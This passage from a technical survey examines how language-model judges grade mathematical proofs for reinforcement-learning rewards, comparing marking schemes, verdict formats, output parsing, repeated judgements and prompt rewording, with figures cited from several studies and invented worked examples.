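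Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that adding a reference proof or a marking scheme helps slightly, but not significantly. This fairly describes the results on the competition proofs, the only ones in their main table. It understates the improvement on the expert-scored proofs, where wrong proofs fell from 61% to 39% of those Qwen3-30B accepted. It is unclear why the results differ between the two sets.

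They also trained versions of Qwen3-30B with extra material in the prompt. On the competition proofs, the judge given marking schemes in both training and testing accepted 150 wrong proofs for every 100 correct ones available. The trained judge from the previous section, which was never given a scheme, accepted 80. The best version, which was given schemes only in testing, accepted 64. It seems to do better mostly because it is stricter. On the expert-scored proofs, the two versions given schemes in testing separated correct from wrong proofs about equally well (d′ of 2.23 and 2.18), but the one trained without schemes had a much higher threshold (0.86 versus 0.42).

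### Worked solutions against marking schemes

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison. It introduces ProofBench, a dataset of 435 proofs that three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. The 429 expert-scored proofs above come from this dataset. Three people with olympiad or Putnam-level experience scored the proofs from 0 to 7, using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Two or more experts scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts could also consult a model's verdict, which may have moved their scores slightly closer to those a model would give.

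Ma and colleagues then had several models score the same proofs with no extra material, with a worked solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. The table gives the average distance, in points, from the expert score. The number in brackets is the bias, the average amount by which the judge scored too high (+) or too low (−).

| Judge | Neither | Worked solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
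| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.63 (+2.36) | 1.86 (+1.43) | 1.35 (+0.04) | 1.53 (+0.72) |
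| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.95 (+3.90) | 3.19 (+3.10) | 3.19 (+3.15) | 3.21 (+3.16) |

Without extra material, every judge scores too high, and the weaker ones score far too high. A worked solution helps them all, though it barely helps DeepSeek-R1. A marking scheme helps much more, except with Llama-3.1-70B, which scores proofs about three points too high whatever the prompt contains. The choice of model matters more than the material. With no extra material, o3 has a smaller error than GPT-4o has with a marking scheme.

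The extra material seems to make a judge better at telling good proofs from bad, not just stricter. With it, o3 gave bad proofs lower scores and good proofs higher ones. Without the material, o3 scored proofs that the experts had given 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too high. For proofs that the experts had given 5 to 7, its scores were 0.8 points higher with the material than without. On one Putnam problem, o3 without the material described a proof as essentially correct and gave it 7. With the solution and scheme, it found that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two versions disagreed most, and 80% of them had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental error in logic.

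A judge seems to need extra material most when it can't solve the problem itself. On problems where o3's own proofs scored 2 or less, o3 overrated other proofs by 1.4 points when it judged them without extra material.

The policy's skill also matters. Ma and colleagues collected expert scores for proofs that two much smaller models wrote for 36 of the problems, and about 70% of these proofs scored zero. On this set, o3's average error was 0.49 points with both kinds of material and 1.76 with neither. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.75 with both and 3.65 with neither. A small policy early in training will write many worthless proofs, and an unaided judge could give them substantial rewards.

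### Following the scheme or treating it as advice

For every judge in the table except o3, adding a worked solution to the marking scheme increased the error. The extra information seems unlikely to have made so many judges worse, and a change in the instructions may explain the increase instead. Judges given only a scheme had to follow it exactly, while those given both were told that the scheme was "advisory guidance, not a script" and that they had to credit a valid alternative argument at the equivalent checkpoints.

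Ma and colleagues tested the instructions separately on three judges, which always had both the solution and the scheme. The strict version requires the judge to award points as the scheme specifies, the flexible version treats the scheme as advice, and the basic version gives little guidance. The last column of the table is Kendall's τ, which measures how well the judge's ranking of the three proofs for each problem agrees with the experts'. It is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

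| Judge | Instruction | Error | Bias | Ranking agreement (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Strict | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| o3 | Flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| o3 | Basic | 1.04 | +0.17 | 0.50 |
| o4-mini | Strict | 1.27 | +0.40 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | Flexible | 1.37 | +0.76 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 1.36 | +0.72 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strict | 1.23 | +0.32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flexible | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.53 |
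| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic | 1.42 | +0.83 | 0.47 |

Ma and colleagues recommend flexible instructions for the strongest judge and strict ones for the other two. The figures support this recommendation if the aim is to match expert scores. The strict version lowers every judge's scores by an average of 0.3 to 0.4 points relative to the flexible one, which offsets a generous judge's bias but makes an unbiased judge too harsh. However, ranking agreement is worse under the strict version for all three judges, so strict instructions appear to correct overly generous scores without improving how the judge assesses solutions.

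Which version is better then depends on how the score is used. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect training, but ranking the proofs less accurately does. This favours the flexible version even for the two weaker judges, but the evidence is weak because the differences in τ are small and each problem has only three proofs to rank.

Once the judge has a scheme, the worked solution seems to add little. With strict instructions and both the scheme and the worked solution, the errors of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 1.10, 1.27 and 1.23. With similarly strict instructions and the scheme alone, they were 1.07, 1.23 and 1.14. These differences are smaller than the margins of error. The worked solution may add little because the scheme already contains its main ideas.

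Some of the scheme's own benefit comes from giving the judge the same schemes that the experts used to score the proofs, which most trainers won't be able to do. Ma and colleagues therefore tested o3 again with new schemes. Its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with schemes from the same model and prompt as the originals, and to 1.20 with schemes that o3 wrote. With only a worked solution, the error was 1.33. Adding the experts' schemes reduced the error by 0.37 points, but adding new ones reduced it by only 0.17 or 0.13, so more than half of the gain probably came from knowing how these particular graders divided up the points. The same caution applies to Qwen3-30B's improvement on the expert-scored proofs.

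The two research groups disagree about whether the material helps a judge choose the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had experts score them all. As a judge, o3 selected better proofs with the solution and scheme than with the solution alone, and did worst with neither. When it had both and proofs were ranked by the median of five scores, the selected proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for perfect selection. Mahdavi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B on the same 29 problems and found that extra material didn't help either model, and Qwen3-235B did worse with it. They averaged 32 verdicts per proof, which may have removed errors that a scheme would otherwise have prevented. With so few problems, choosing a different proof for just one of them also changes accuracy by more than three percentage points.

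### How people and models write marking schemes

Competitions rarely publish their marking schemes, so Ma and colleagues had a model write them. The model receives the problem and an official solution, which it must treat as correct. Following guidance by the olympiad coach Evan Chen, it produces three lists:

- *Checkpoints* are steps that earn points, 7 in total. At least 4 points go to the main ideas and at most 3 to routine work. If the official solution offers several routes, each gets its own chain of checkpoints, and the judge counts only the best chain.
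- *Zero-credit items* are things that look like progress but earn nothing, such as restating the problem or making a conjecture without proof.
- *Deductions* are fixed penalties for typical mistakes, or caps such as "at most 5 out of 7". The judge applies only the largest one.

Two experts rated trial schemes from 0 to 3. They preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's schemes to o3's and found that adding an example scheme to the prompt didn't help. Both experts gave 35 of the 36 schemes in the second trial a 2 or a 3. They judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality, which leaves about one in seven questionable. In training, a bad scheme is worse than a random error by the judge because it distorts the reward for every solution to that problem.

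The experts complained mainly that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula, so a policy could learn to collect points by listing relevant lemmas. They also noticed that partial credit tended to follow the steps of the official solution. For one problem that asked for a bound, the human-written scheme gave points based on how strong a bound the contestant proved, by any method. The model's scheme gave points for steps in the official proof, so a contestant who proved a weaker bound another way might get nothing.

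Qu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write schemes in the same three-part format for their set of about 5,000 problems. In one of their examples, a student earns 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats. The solutions from the forum often contained gaps or contradicted each other, so the team used a small model, GPT-5-Nano, to detect and remove such cases. The model writing a scheme has to treat the solution as correct, so any error the filter misses can end up in the scheme. The judge must also be able to apply the scheme, and Qu and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models they tried could not reliably check every item in one.

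*RefGrader* derives its schemes from several worked solutions instead of one. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, a different team from the Mahdavi group above, divided the work into five steps, each a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. Sort solutions from a mathematics forum into groups that use the same main ideas in the same order, and choose a short, clear representative of each group.
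2. Find the representative whose main ideas best match the solution under review.
3. Break that representative down into its main ideas and the smaller steps that each requires.
4. Divide 7 points among the main ideas, with rules for partial credit.
5. Look for errors in the solution, both directly and by checking for contradictions with the representative, and then score it against the scheme.

The matching step is meant to protect alternative proofs, because a solution by an unusual route gets a scheme for that route if anyone on the forum has used it. But the judge always receives the nearest match, even if nothing comes close. The representative may also be wrong, because the instructions for the first step keep every genuine attempt at a solution, including incorrect ones. The fifth step treats a contradiction with the representative as an error in the new solution, so a correct proof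 could lose points if the representative is faulty.

The team tested the method on model-written solutions to problems from the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad, and on 90 solutions to problems from the IMO Shortlist, from which the IMO selects its problems. Without extra material, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores differed from the human ones by 2.32 points on the first set and 1.76 on the second. Giving every solution the average score would have been more accurate, with errors of 1.87 and 1.68. A matched solution alone reduced the errors to 2.27 and 1.58, and a scheme reduced them to 1.49 and 1.26. Averaging repeated scores from the simpler methods didn't consistently help, so the improvement doesn't come just from more computation.

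By contrast, the correlation with human scores on the Shortlist problems rose from 0.60 to 0.70 with a matched solution, and only to 0.73 with a scheme as well. The solution accounted for most of the improvement in ranking proofs, and the scheme mainly corrected how many points each received. With neither, the judge almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to worthless attempts, and a matched solution alone only partly corrected this.

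The way the scheme divides the points also affected the error. One version gave more points for ideas that were harder to think of. Another gave points for the intermediate results that the solution proved, whatever the method. Both did better than the plain scheme, with errors of 1.33 and 1.26 on the olympiad problems and about 1.2 on the Shortlist. Combining the two did worse than using either alone. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues suggest that they conflict because the difficulty of an idea is specific to a particular solution, while an intermediate result need not be.

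The grouping, the analysis and the scheme depend only on the problem and its known solutions, so the system can prepare them once and reuse them. Only two of the five steps, matching and scoring, have to be repeated for each new solution.

### Scoring a flawed proof

An invented example shows how a judge applies a scheme and where it can go wrong. Suppose the problem about lines in a plane now asks for a proof that n straight lines create at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2 regions, and that some arrangement reaches this number. The policy writes:

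> The empty plane is one region. The nth line crosses all n − 1 earlier lines at different points, so they cut it into n pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the nth line adds n regions. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 + … + n = 1 + n(n + 1)/2.

The mistake is in the second sentence. Some lines may be parallel, or three may meet at one point, and then the new line has fewer pieces. Writing "at most n pieces" would repair the upper bound. The proof also never shows that the lines can be arranged so that all crossings are separate.

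| Checkpoint | Worth | Awarded | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the lines one at a time, starting from one region | 1 | 1 | Present |
| Proves that the earlier lines cut the nth line into at most n pieces | 2 | 0 | Ignores parallel lines and shared crossings |
| Explains why each piece adds one region | 2 | 2 | Present |
| Adds up the increases | 1 | 1 | The sum is correct |
| Shows that some arrangement reaches the bound | 1 | 0 | Assumes that one exists |

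The subtotal is 4. The scheme gives no credit to a solution that "checks small cases and extends the pattern", which applies to the original solution about four lines but not to this proof. The scheme's only deduction is one point for assuming that all the lines cross at separate points. A judge that follows the scheme mechanically subtracts this point and gives 3, although the proof has already lost two checkpoints because of the same assumption. A judge that treats the scheme as advice might give one of the two points for the second checkpoint, because the repair is so small, and reach 5. If 5 is the pass mark, as in the OPC prompt, only the second judge passes the proof. The scheme would be less ambiguous if it limited deductions to flaws for which the proof hasn't already lost a checkpoint.

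Ma and colleagues found this kind of double penalty when they examined 50 proofs on which their best judge, o3 given both kinds of material, was repeatedly off by two points or more. They also found the opposite error in some proofs, which had the sections and lemmas the scheme led the judge to expect and received high scores even though the central claim was false. A scheme makes it easier to check whether each expected part is present, and a judge may do that instead of checking whether the part is correct.

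A correct proof that takes a different approach can score lower than the flawed one. One such proof starts by rotating the plane so that no line is horizontal. If a region has a lowest point, that point is where lines cross, and there are at most n(n − 1)/2 such regions, one for each pair of lines. The other regions extend downwards forever. A horizontal line drawn below all the crossings passes through each of these regions once, so there are n + 1 of them. The total is therefore at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2, and it equals this number if no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point.

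This proof is complete once it includes an example of such an arrangement, but it never adds lines one at a time or cuts a line into pieces. A judge that follows the scheme exactly can justify at most 2 points, for the sum and the arrangement. Flexible instructions let it award all 7, but it then has to verify the unfamiliar argument with little help from the scheme. A second chain of checkpoints would help if the scheme's writer knows of this proof.

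## What form the verdict should take

The flawed proof about n lines earned partial credit under a marking scheme, but it would probably have earned none under a yes-or-no prompt. The form of the verdict therefore affects the reward even when the judge finds the same flaws.

### Five forms for one judgement

The table shows what a judge might write about that proof under five forms of verdict, if each of the proof's four sentences counts as a step. All the scores are invented.

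| Form | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | VERDICT: INCORRECT | 0 |
| Mark from 0 to 7 | SCORE: 4 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| Weighted criteria | {"resolution": 0.6, "reasoning": 0.5, "completeness": 0.5, "accuracy": 0.8} | 0.58 |
| Mark per step | STEP 1: PASS, STEP 2: FAIL, STEP 3: PASS, STEP 4: PASS | 0 if every step must pass |
| Probability of the verdict | VERDICT: INCORRECT (the model gave "CORRECT" a probability of 0.12) | 0.12 |

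A yes-or-no verdict gives a proof that needs only a short repair the same result as a page of nonsense. Other forms of verdict can distinguish the two, but they also give the judge more ways to be wrong.

### Yes or no, or a mark out of seven

Two studies, by Dekoninck and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, found that 0–7 marks worked better than yes or no when a judge had to pick the best of several proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on proofs from both studies, averaging 32 judgements per proof, and found that 0–7 marks had no consistent advantage in picking a correct proof. The marks did help when success was measured by the chosen proof's expert score. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the 0–7 prompt is better at finding the best incorrect proof.

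If one wrong proof deserves 5 points and another deserves 1, a good yes-or-no judge rejects both every time, so its verdicts can't distinguish the better proof from the worse one.

The number of times the judge scores each proof may explain part of the conflict between the studies. The average of 32 yes-or-no verdicts can take 33 different values, so it's already a graded score. The average of five verdicts can take only six, which leaves many ties among 16 proofs, so a 0–7 scale can add more information. Ma and colleagues used five scores per proof for their best selection result.

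There is also very little data. One test set has 60 problems with 8 proofs each. The other has 29 problems with 16 proofs each, but only 14 of these problems have a correct proof, so no form of verdict can succeed on the other 15. If two forms led to different outcomes on five problems and the same form did better on all five, a result that one-sided would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

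A trainer who wants to compare marks with yes-or-no verdicts can copy two prompts that Mahdavi and colleagues published. Both contain the same description of what each mark means, so the stated standard stays the same. The judge gives a mark in response to one prompt, and in response to the other it answers yes if the proof would score 6 or 7 and no otherwise.

In training, a graded score can reward partial progress, and the trainer can change the pass mark without judging anything again. But GRPO can magnify meaningless differences between scores. Suppose the policy writes four equally bad proofs, and random variation leads the judge to score them 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.52. The average is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. They would be the same if the judge had accepted two of the proofs and rejected the other two. A yes-or-no judge that rejected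 all four would have produced no update, which is better here.

Whole-number marks reduce this problem, because rounding often removes small differences. Another option is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) does this by using a variant called Dr. GRPO.

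### Weighted criteria

A prompt can also ask for several scores and leave the software to combine them. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoDiQ*, developed a method for generating difficult questions and then trained a small policy on the results, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The judge scores each solution from 0 to 1 on four criteria, and the reward is

r = 0.20 × resolution + 0.35 × reasoning + 0.25 × completeness + 0.20 × accuracy.

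"Resolution" is how fully the solution deals with the question, and "completeness" is whether it includes all the necessary steps and explanations. With the scores in the table above, r = 0.12 + 0.175 + 0.125 + 0.16 = 0.58.

A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. A solution that scores zero for reasoning can still earn 0.65 if the judge gives it full marks for everything else. A correct but terse solution can lose up to 0.25 for completeness. The criteria also overlap, since a calculation error could lower both reasoning and accuracy, so it is hard to know how much correctness really counts. For mathematics, it would be safer to make sound reasoning a condition of any reward and use the other scores only to rank the solutions that meet it.

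Separate criteria can accommodate special cases, such as questions with no answer. Human experts found that about 82% of the generated questions that passed the automatic checks were solvable, so the policy would sometimes face one that wasn't. If a solution correctly points out that the question has no answer, the judge gives it between 0.8 and 1.0 for resolution.

The trained policy's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 63.1% to 70.6%, but Peng and colleagues were testing the effect of progressively harder questions, so the result is not evidence that weighted criteria work better than any other form of verdict.

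Ackermann and colleagues had their judge give two marks from 1 to 5, one for correctness and one for coherence, and used only the correctness mark for the judge's part of the reward. Asking for a separate coherence mark might still discourage the judge from counting good presentation as correctness.

### A mark for every step

Mahdavi and colleagues also tried judging each step separately. The judge first split the proof into steps. It then received the proof once for each step, with that step highlighted, and marked the step as correct or incorrect. The proof passed only if every step was marked correct.

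Requiring the judge to accept every step is harsh because each step adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another. A correct proof with n steps then passes with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for 5 steps, 60% for 10, 36% for 20 and 13% for 40. To accept 90% of correct 20-step proofs, the judge could reject only about 0.5% of correct steps. In practice, false alarms are probably not independent, since a judge that wrongly rejects one step may also reject similar ones, and this would reduce the number of correct proofs rejected. But longer correct proofs would still tend to fail more often, and a policy trained on this reward could learn to write fewer steps.

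The rule also rejects some wrong proofs only because the judge objects to correct steps. If a 20-step proof has one error that the judge misses 40% of the time, and the judge accepts each correct step 95% of the time, the proof passes with probability 0.40 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 15%. Without the mistaken objections to correct steps, the false-positive rate would be 40%.

The test used the 429 expert-scored proofs, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The d′ and c values are new calculations using the method from the earlier sections.

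| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 74% | 79% | 89% | 2.20 | 0.31 |
| Every step must pass | 89% | 36% | 85% | 1.91 | 1.30 |

Judging by steps affected this judge much as the strict GIMO prompt did. Its threshold for accepting a solution rose sharply, and its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, if anything, fell. The recall matches the 20-step example only by coincidence. *Right Is Not Enough* had reported better results from a step-based method, and Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that a less strict way of combining the step judgments would help.

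One way to reduce false rejections is to take a majority vote on each step before combining the step verdicts. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a majority of five independent verdicts wrongly rejects a correct step only about 0.1% of the time, so about 98% of correct 20-step proofs would pass. Voting on the combined verdicts instead makes false rejections more common. At the same false-alarm rate, a single pass through all 20 steps accepts a correct proof about 36% of the time, while a majority of five passes accepts it only about 25% of the time. Voting on each step takes 100 calls for a 20-step proof and works this well only if the false alarms are random.

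Another approach is to stop combining the marks into one verdict. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the policy numbers its steps and the judge receives a marking scheme for the problem. For each item, the judge reports whether the solution meets the description and at which step, so an output line might read "ITEM 3: YES, STEP 2". Items that describe good practice add to that step's reward, and items that describe known mistakes subtract from it. The software compares each step's total with the totals for the same-numbered step in the policy's other solutions to the problem. It then adds the result to the advantage from the final answer, but only for the tokens in that step. A false alarm therefore mainly affects the reward for one step.

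Xie and colleagues examined about 1,000 solutions by a small model to show why a single score is too coarse. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% were right. The all-steps rule would have rejected half of the solutions with right answers, since 194 of the 388 had at least one wrong step, even though they averaged only five steps each.

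Across six mathematical benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with step rewards averaged 3.57 points higher than one trained with a single score from a marking scheme. The two methods also differ in how they combine the scheme with the final-answer reward, so the step rewards may not explain the whole difference. A weakness of the step-reward method is that it compares steps with the same number, although step 2 may be a definition in one solution and the main argument in another.

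### Reading the probability of the verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. When the judge reaches the verdict, software can read the probability of "CORRECT" and use it as the score, which distinguishes a confident verdict from a doubtful one. Software can also use the probabilities when the verdict is a numerical mark. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes G-Eval, a method for grading generated text that averages the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.1.

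Gadetsky and colleagues apply the idea to individual steps. They place a "+" or "−" after each step and read the probability the model assigns to each sign. Suppose the probabilities of "+" for the proof about n lines are 0.98, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, each calculated with a "+" after all earlier steps. The score for a first error at step 2 is 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 0.69, and the score for no error is 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25. The highest-scoring verdict is that the proof first goes wrong at step 2, which is correct.

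Multiplying the step probabilities raises the same problem as requiring every step to pass, since twenty steps at 0.95 each again give 0.36. When Gadetsky and colleagues used a trained version of their judge to choose among answers, the probability after the last step worked slightly better than the product.

Without training, these scores were poor. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, Qwen2.5-14B got 49.8 on grade-school problems and 29.4 on one of the olympiad sets. The benchmark result combines accuracy on flawed and error-free solutions, and 100 is perfect. Training without human labels raised these results to 58.3 and 42.7. The experiment didn't compare the probabilities with verdicts written out by the same model, so it doesn't show which is more reliable.

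Verdict probabilities are probably least useful when the judge reasons at length, because its analysis has usually stated the conclusion before it writes the verdict. The probability will then be close to 0 or 1, even if another run would have reached the opposite conclusion. Repeating the whole judgement measures the judge's uncertainty better. Software that uses the probability must read it at the first token where the possible verdicts differ, which is simpler with "Yes" and "No" than with long phrases.

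*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the verdict's probability to divide the reward among the solution's tokens. The judge answers "True" or "False" to each weighted criterion, and the software calculates how much each token contributed to the probability of that answer and shares out the reward accordingly. This gives the policy detailed feedback without any step marks. The main experiments use medical and scientific questions. In mathematics, a false but persuasive claim could easily contribute a lot to a "True" verdict.

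### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on those before it, so an explanation written after the verdict can't change the verdict. A prompt should therefore usually ask for the analysis first, unless the judge is a "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured how much this reasoning helps. They had small Qwen3 models, which can run with thinking on or off, choose the better of two responses. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results on reasoning questions, where guessing would give 50%.

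| Setup | Accuracy | Computation (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking (baseline) | 77.1% | 1.00 |
| With written criteria | 78.5% | 1.26 |
| With another model's answer as a reference | 85.7% | 1.55 |
| With several verdicts combined | 77.8% | 3.00 |
| With seven worked examples | 79.2% | 8.74 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 2.45 |

Thinking was by far the best use of extra computation. Combining several quick verdicts used more computation and gained less than one point. The thinking judge also kept the same preference 96% of the time on these questions when the order of the responses was swapped, compared with 76% without thinking. Across all the question types in the benchmark, thinking raised this model's accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.82 times the computation.

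These are small models choosing between two responses, so the figures don't measure how many wrong proofs a thinking judge would accept when grading them one at a time. Thinking also can't make up for a model that is too weak. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on a set of difficult conversational comparisons with or without thinking.

Several published prompts would be risky with a non-thinking judge. GIMO puts a summary with the final verdict at the very start of the response, before the detailed check. In the 0–7 prompts that Mahdavi and colleagues used, the score comes before the assessment, and in one version the assessment must show how the points add up to that score. Their judges were thinking models, so the order probably did little harm. The prompt that Ackermann and colleagues wrote for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge puts the analysis first but limits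 it to one sentence.

### Output format and parsing

The software still has to extract the verdict from the response, and mathematical notation can break the parsing. In JSON, a common format for structured data, a backslash starts an escape sequence. A judge that quotes the LaTeX command `\sum` inside a JSON string produces invalid JSON, while `\frac` parses without an error but becomes a control character followed by "rac". In XML, a plain inequality such as a < b is an error because "<" opens a tag. A 0–7 prompt that requires well-formed XML and also asks the judge to cite specific claims risks this error. It is safer to let the judge write its analysis as ordinary text and have the parser look only for a short verdict at the end, because the judge may quote a solution that contains a line like "VERDICT: CORRECT".

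If 3% of responses can't be parsed and the software counts them as rejections, a judge's recall drops from 95% to about 92%. The loss may mostly affect difficult solutions, because the judge writes more about them and is more likely to reach the token limit. GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 32,500 tokens per judgement on the final-answer problems with the OPC prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues allowed 100,000 tokens, but a limit of 32,000 would have cut off many judgements before the verdict.

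Peng and colleagues check that the four scores the judge returns are valid and allow up to three attempts. If 3% of attempts fail at random, all three fail for only about 3 solutions in 100,000. But if a particular solution always causes the judge to break the format, trying again won't help. In that case, leaving the solution out of the GRPO group seems better than giving it a zero for the judge's formatting error. Peng and colleagues also cut off solutions after 16,384 tokens, which could remove the final answer from a long solution before the judge sees it.

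The best format can depend on the judge model. Ackermann and colleagues asked their Qwen2.5 judges to reply in XML tags, but switched to plain labels such as "Correctness_score:" for a Qwen3 judge because it performed better with them, though they don't say by how much. A trainer who changes judges should therefore check the format again, even if every response still parses.

### Repeated judgements

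The same judge with the same prompt can accept a proof in one run and reject it in the next. If a single run accepts a particular proof with probability p, the average of n yes-or-no verdicts estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, this is 0.22 with 5 verdicts, 0.09 with 32 and 0.06 with 64, so each additional verdict reduces the error less than the last. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging improved the choice of proof up to about 32 judgements per proof, after which results levelled off.

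Judging each proof many times takes a lot of compute. Judging 16 proofs 32 times each takes 512 calls, or about 6.5 million tokens at the average length of GPT-OSS-120B's judgements on the expert-scored proofs. For larger numbers of candidates, Mahdavi and colleagues first run a knockout tournament in which the model compares two proofs at a time. Reducing 256 proofs to 16 takes 240 comparisons, and judging the remaining 16 takes another 512 calls. Judging all 256 would take 8,192 calls. On one olympiad problem near the limit of what GPT-OSS-120B could solve, this method chose a correct proof half the time.

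Averaging brings the score closer to p, the probability that a single run accepts the proof, but p may be wrong. A majority of five runs accepts a wrong proof 16% of the time if p is 0.3 and 94% of the time if p is 0.8. With 31 runs, the rates are about 1% and almost 100%. Repetition therefore reduces random errors but reinforces errors that most runs share. This would explain why a majority of five didn't stop GPT-5 from accepting wrong olympiad proofs.

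Even when most runs accept a wrong proof, one may still have found the flaw. If each run accepts the proof with probability p = 0.8, at least one of five runs rejects it 67% of the time, but a majority vote usually still accepts it. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one of their judges' judgements often identified the mistake, so they gave the model the problem, the proof and several judgements, and had it choose the best judgement. The table gives the results on the 204 competition proofs, with the last column calculated as before.

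| Judge | Method | Precision | Recall | Wrong proofs accepted per 100 correct proofs available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Usual judgement | 46% | 99% | 115 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Best of several judgements | 54% | 91% | 76 |
| Qwen3-30B | Usual judgement | 23% | 100% | 337 |
| Qwen3-30B | Best of several judgements | 31% | 94% | 214 |

Both judges accepted about a third fewer wrong proofs, but rejected 5 to 8 more of every 100 correct ones. The method didn't help them pick the best of several proofs, where the threshold for accepting a proof matters little, so most of the improvement probably came from a higher threshold. Requiring more verdicts to agree might have a similar effect at lower cost.

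None of this helps if every run makes the same mistake. Using different models as judges could help, but when Mahdavi and colleagues averaged scores from several models, the combination generally chose proofs no better than the best single judge did. The one combination that did better included a small judge trained on proofs from the same dataset as the test. The models may make many of the same mistakes, or the weaker judges may have made the average less accurate than the best judge's scores.

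## Testing whether rewording changes the scores

When a trainer edits a reward prompt and the scores change, the judge may be following a new instruction, or it may be reacting to new wording that means the same as the old. The verdicts may also have changed by chance, as they can even when the prompt stays the same.

People use "prompt sensitivity" to describe both score changes caused by a new standard for what counts as correct and those caused by a paraphrase. Scores should change when the standard does, and a judge whose scores stayed the same would not be following its instructions. Any change caused by a paraphrase alone is an error.

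### Paraphrases and changed standards

The table gives three invented pairs of instructions.

| Relation | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Accept the solution if every step follows from the problem or from earlier steps. Otherwise reject it. | Reject the solution if any step does not follow from the problem or from earlier steps. Otherwise accept it. |
| Changed standard | Reject the solution if it skips any step. | Reject the solution if it skips a step that a good student could not fill in at once. |
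| Only looks like a paraphrase | Accept the solution unless you find an error. | Accept the solution only if you can confirm every step. |

The two wordings in the last pair set different thresholds for accepting a solution, which is easy to miss. Under both, the judge should accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones, and the verdicts match whenever it can settle every step. But on a hard problem, the judge will often meet a step that it can neither confirm nor refute. "Unless you find an error" then leads it to accept the solution, while "only if you can confirm every step" leads it to reject the solution.

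One can check whether two wordings are paraphrases by looking for a solution that a careful reader would have to judge differently under each. A solution that expands (x + 1)³ without showing the working is an example for the changed standard, but no such solution exists for the paraphrase. By this check, General Summary, OPC and GIMO are not paraphrases of one another, so the large differences between their results are weak evidence of how judges react to wording alone.

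### Separating wording from chance

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of paraphrasing by having each judge assess every item four times, twice under wording A and twice under wording B. Two figures come out of this:

- *Agreement between wordings* is the share of items that get the same verdict under A and B.
- *Self-agreement* is the share that get the same verdict when the judge sees the same wording twice.

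The measure is the agreement between wordings minus the self-agreement. It is negative if rewording the prompt changes more verdicts than rerunning it. The calculation is easy to do because it needs no labels, but for the same reason a judge that accepts every solution gets a perfect result.

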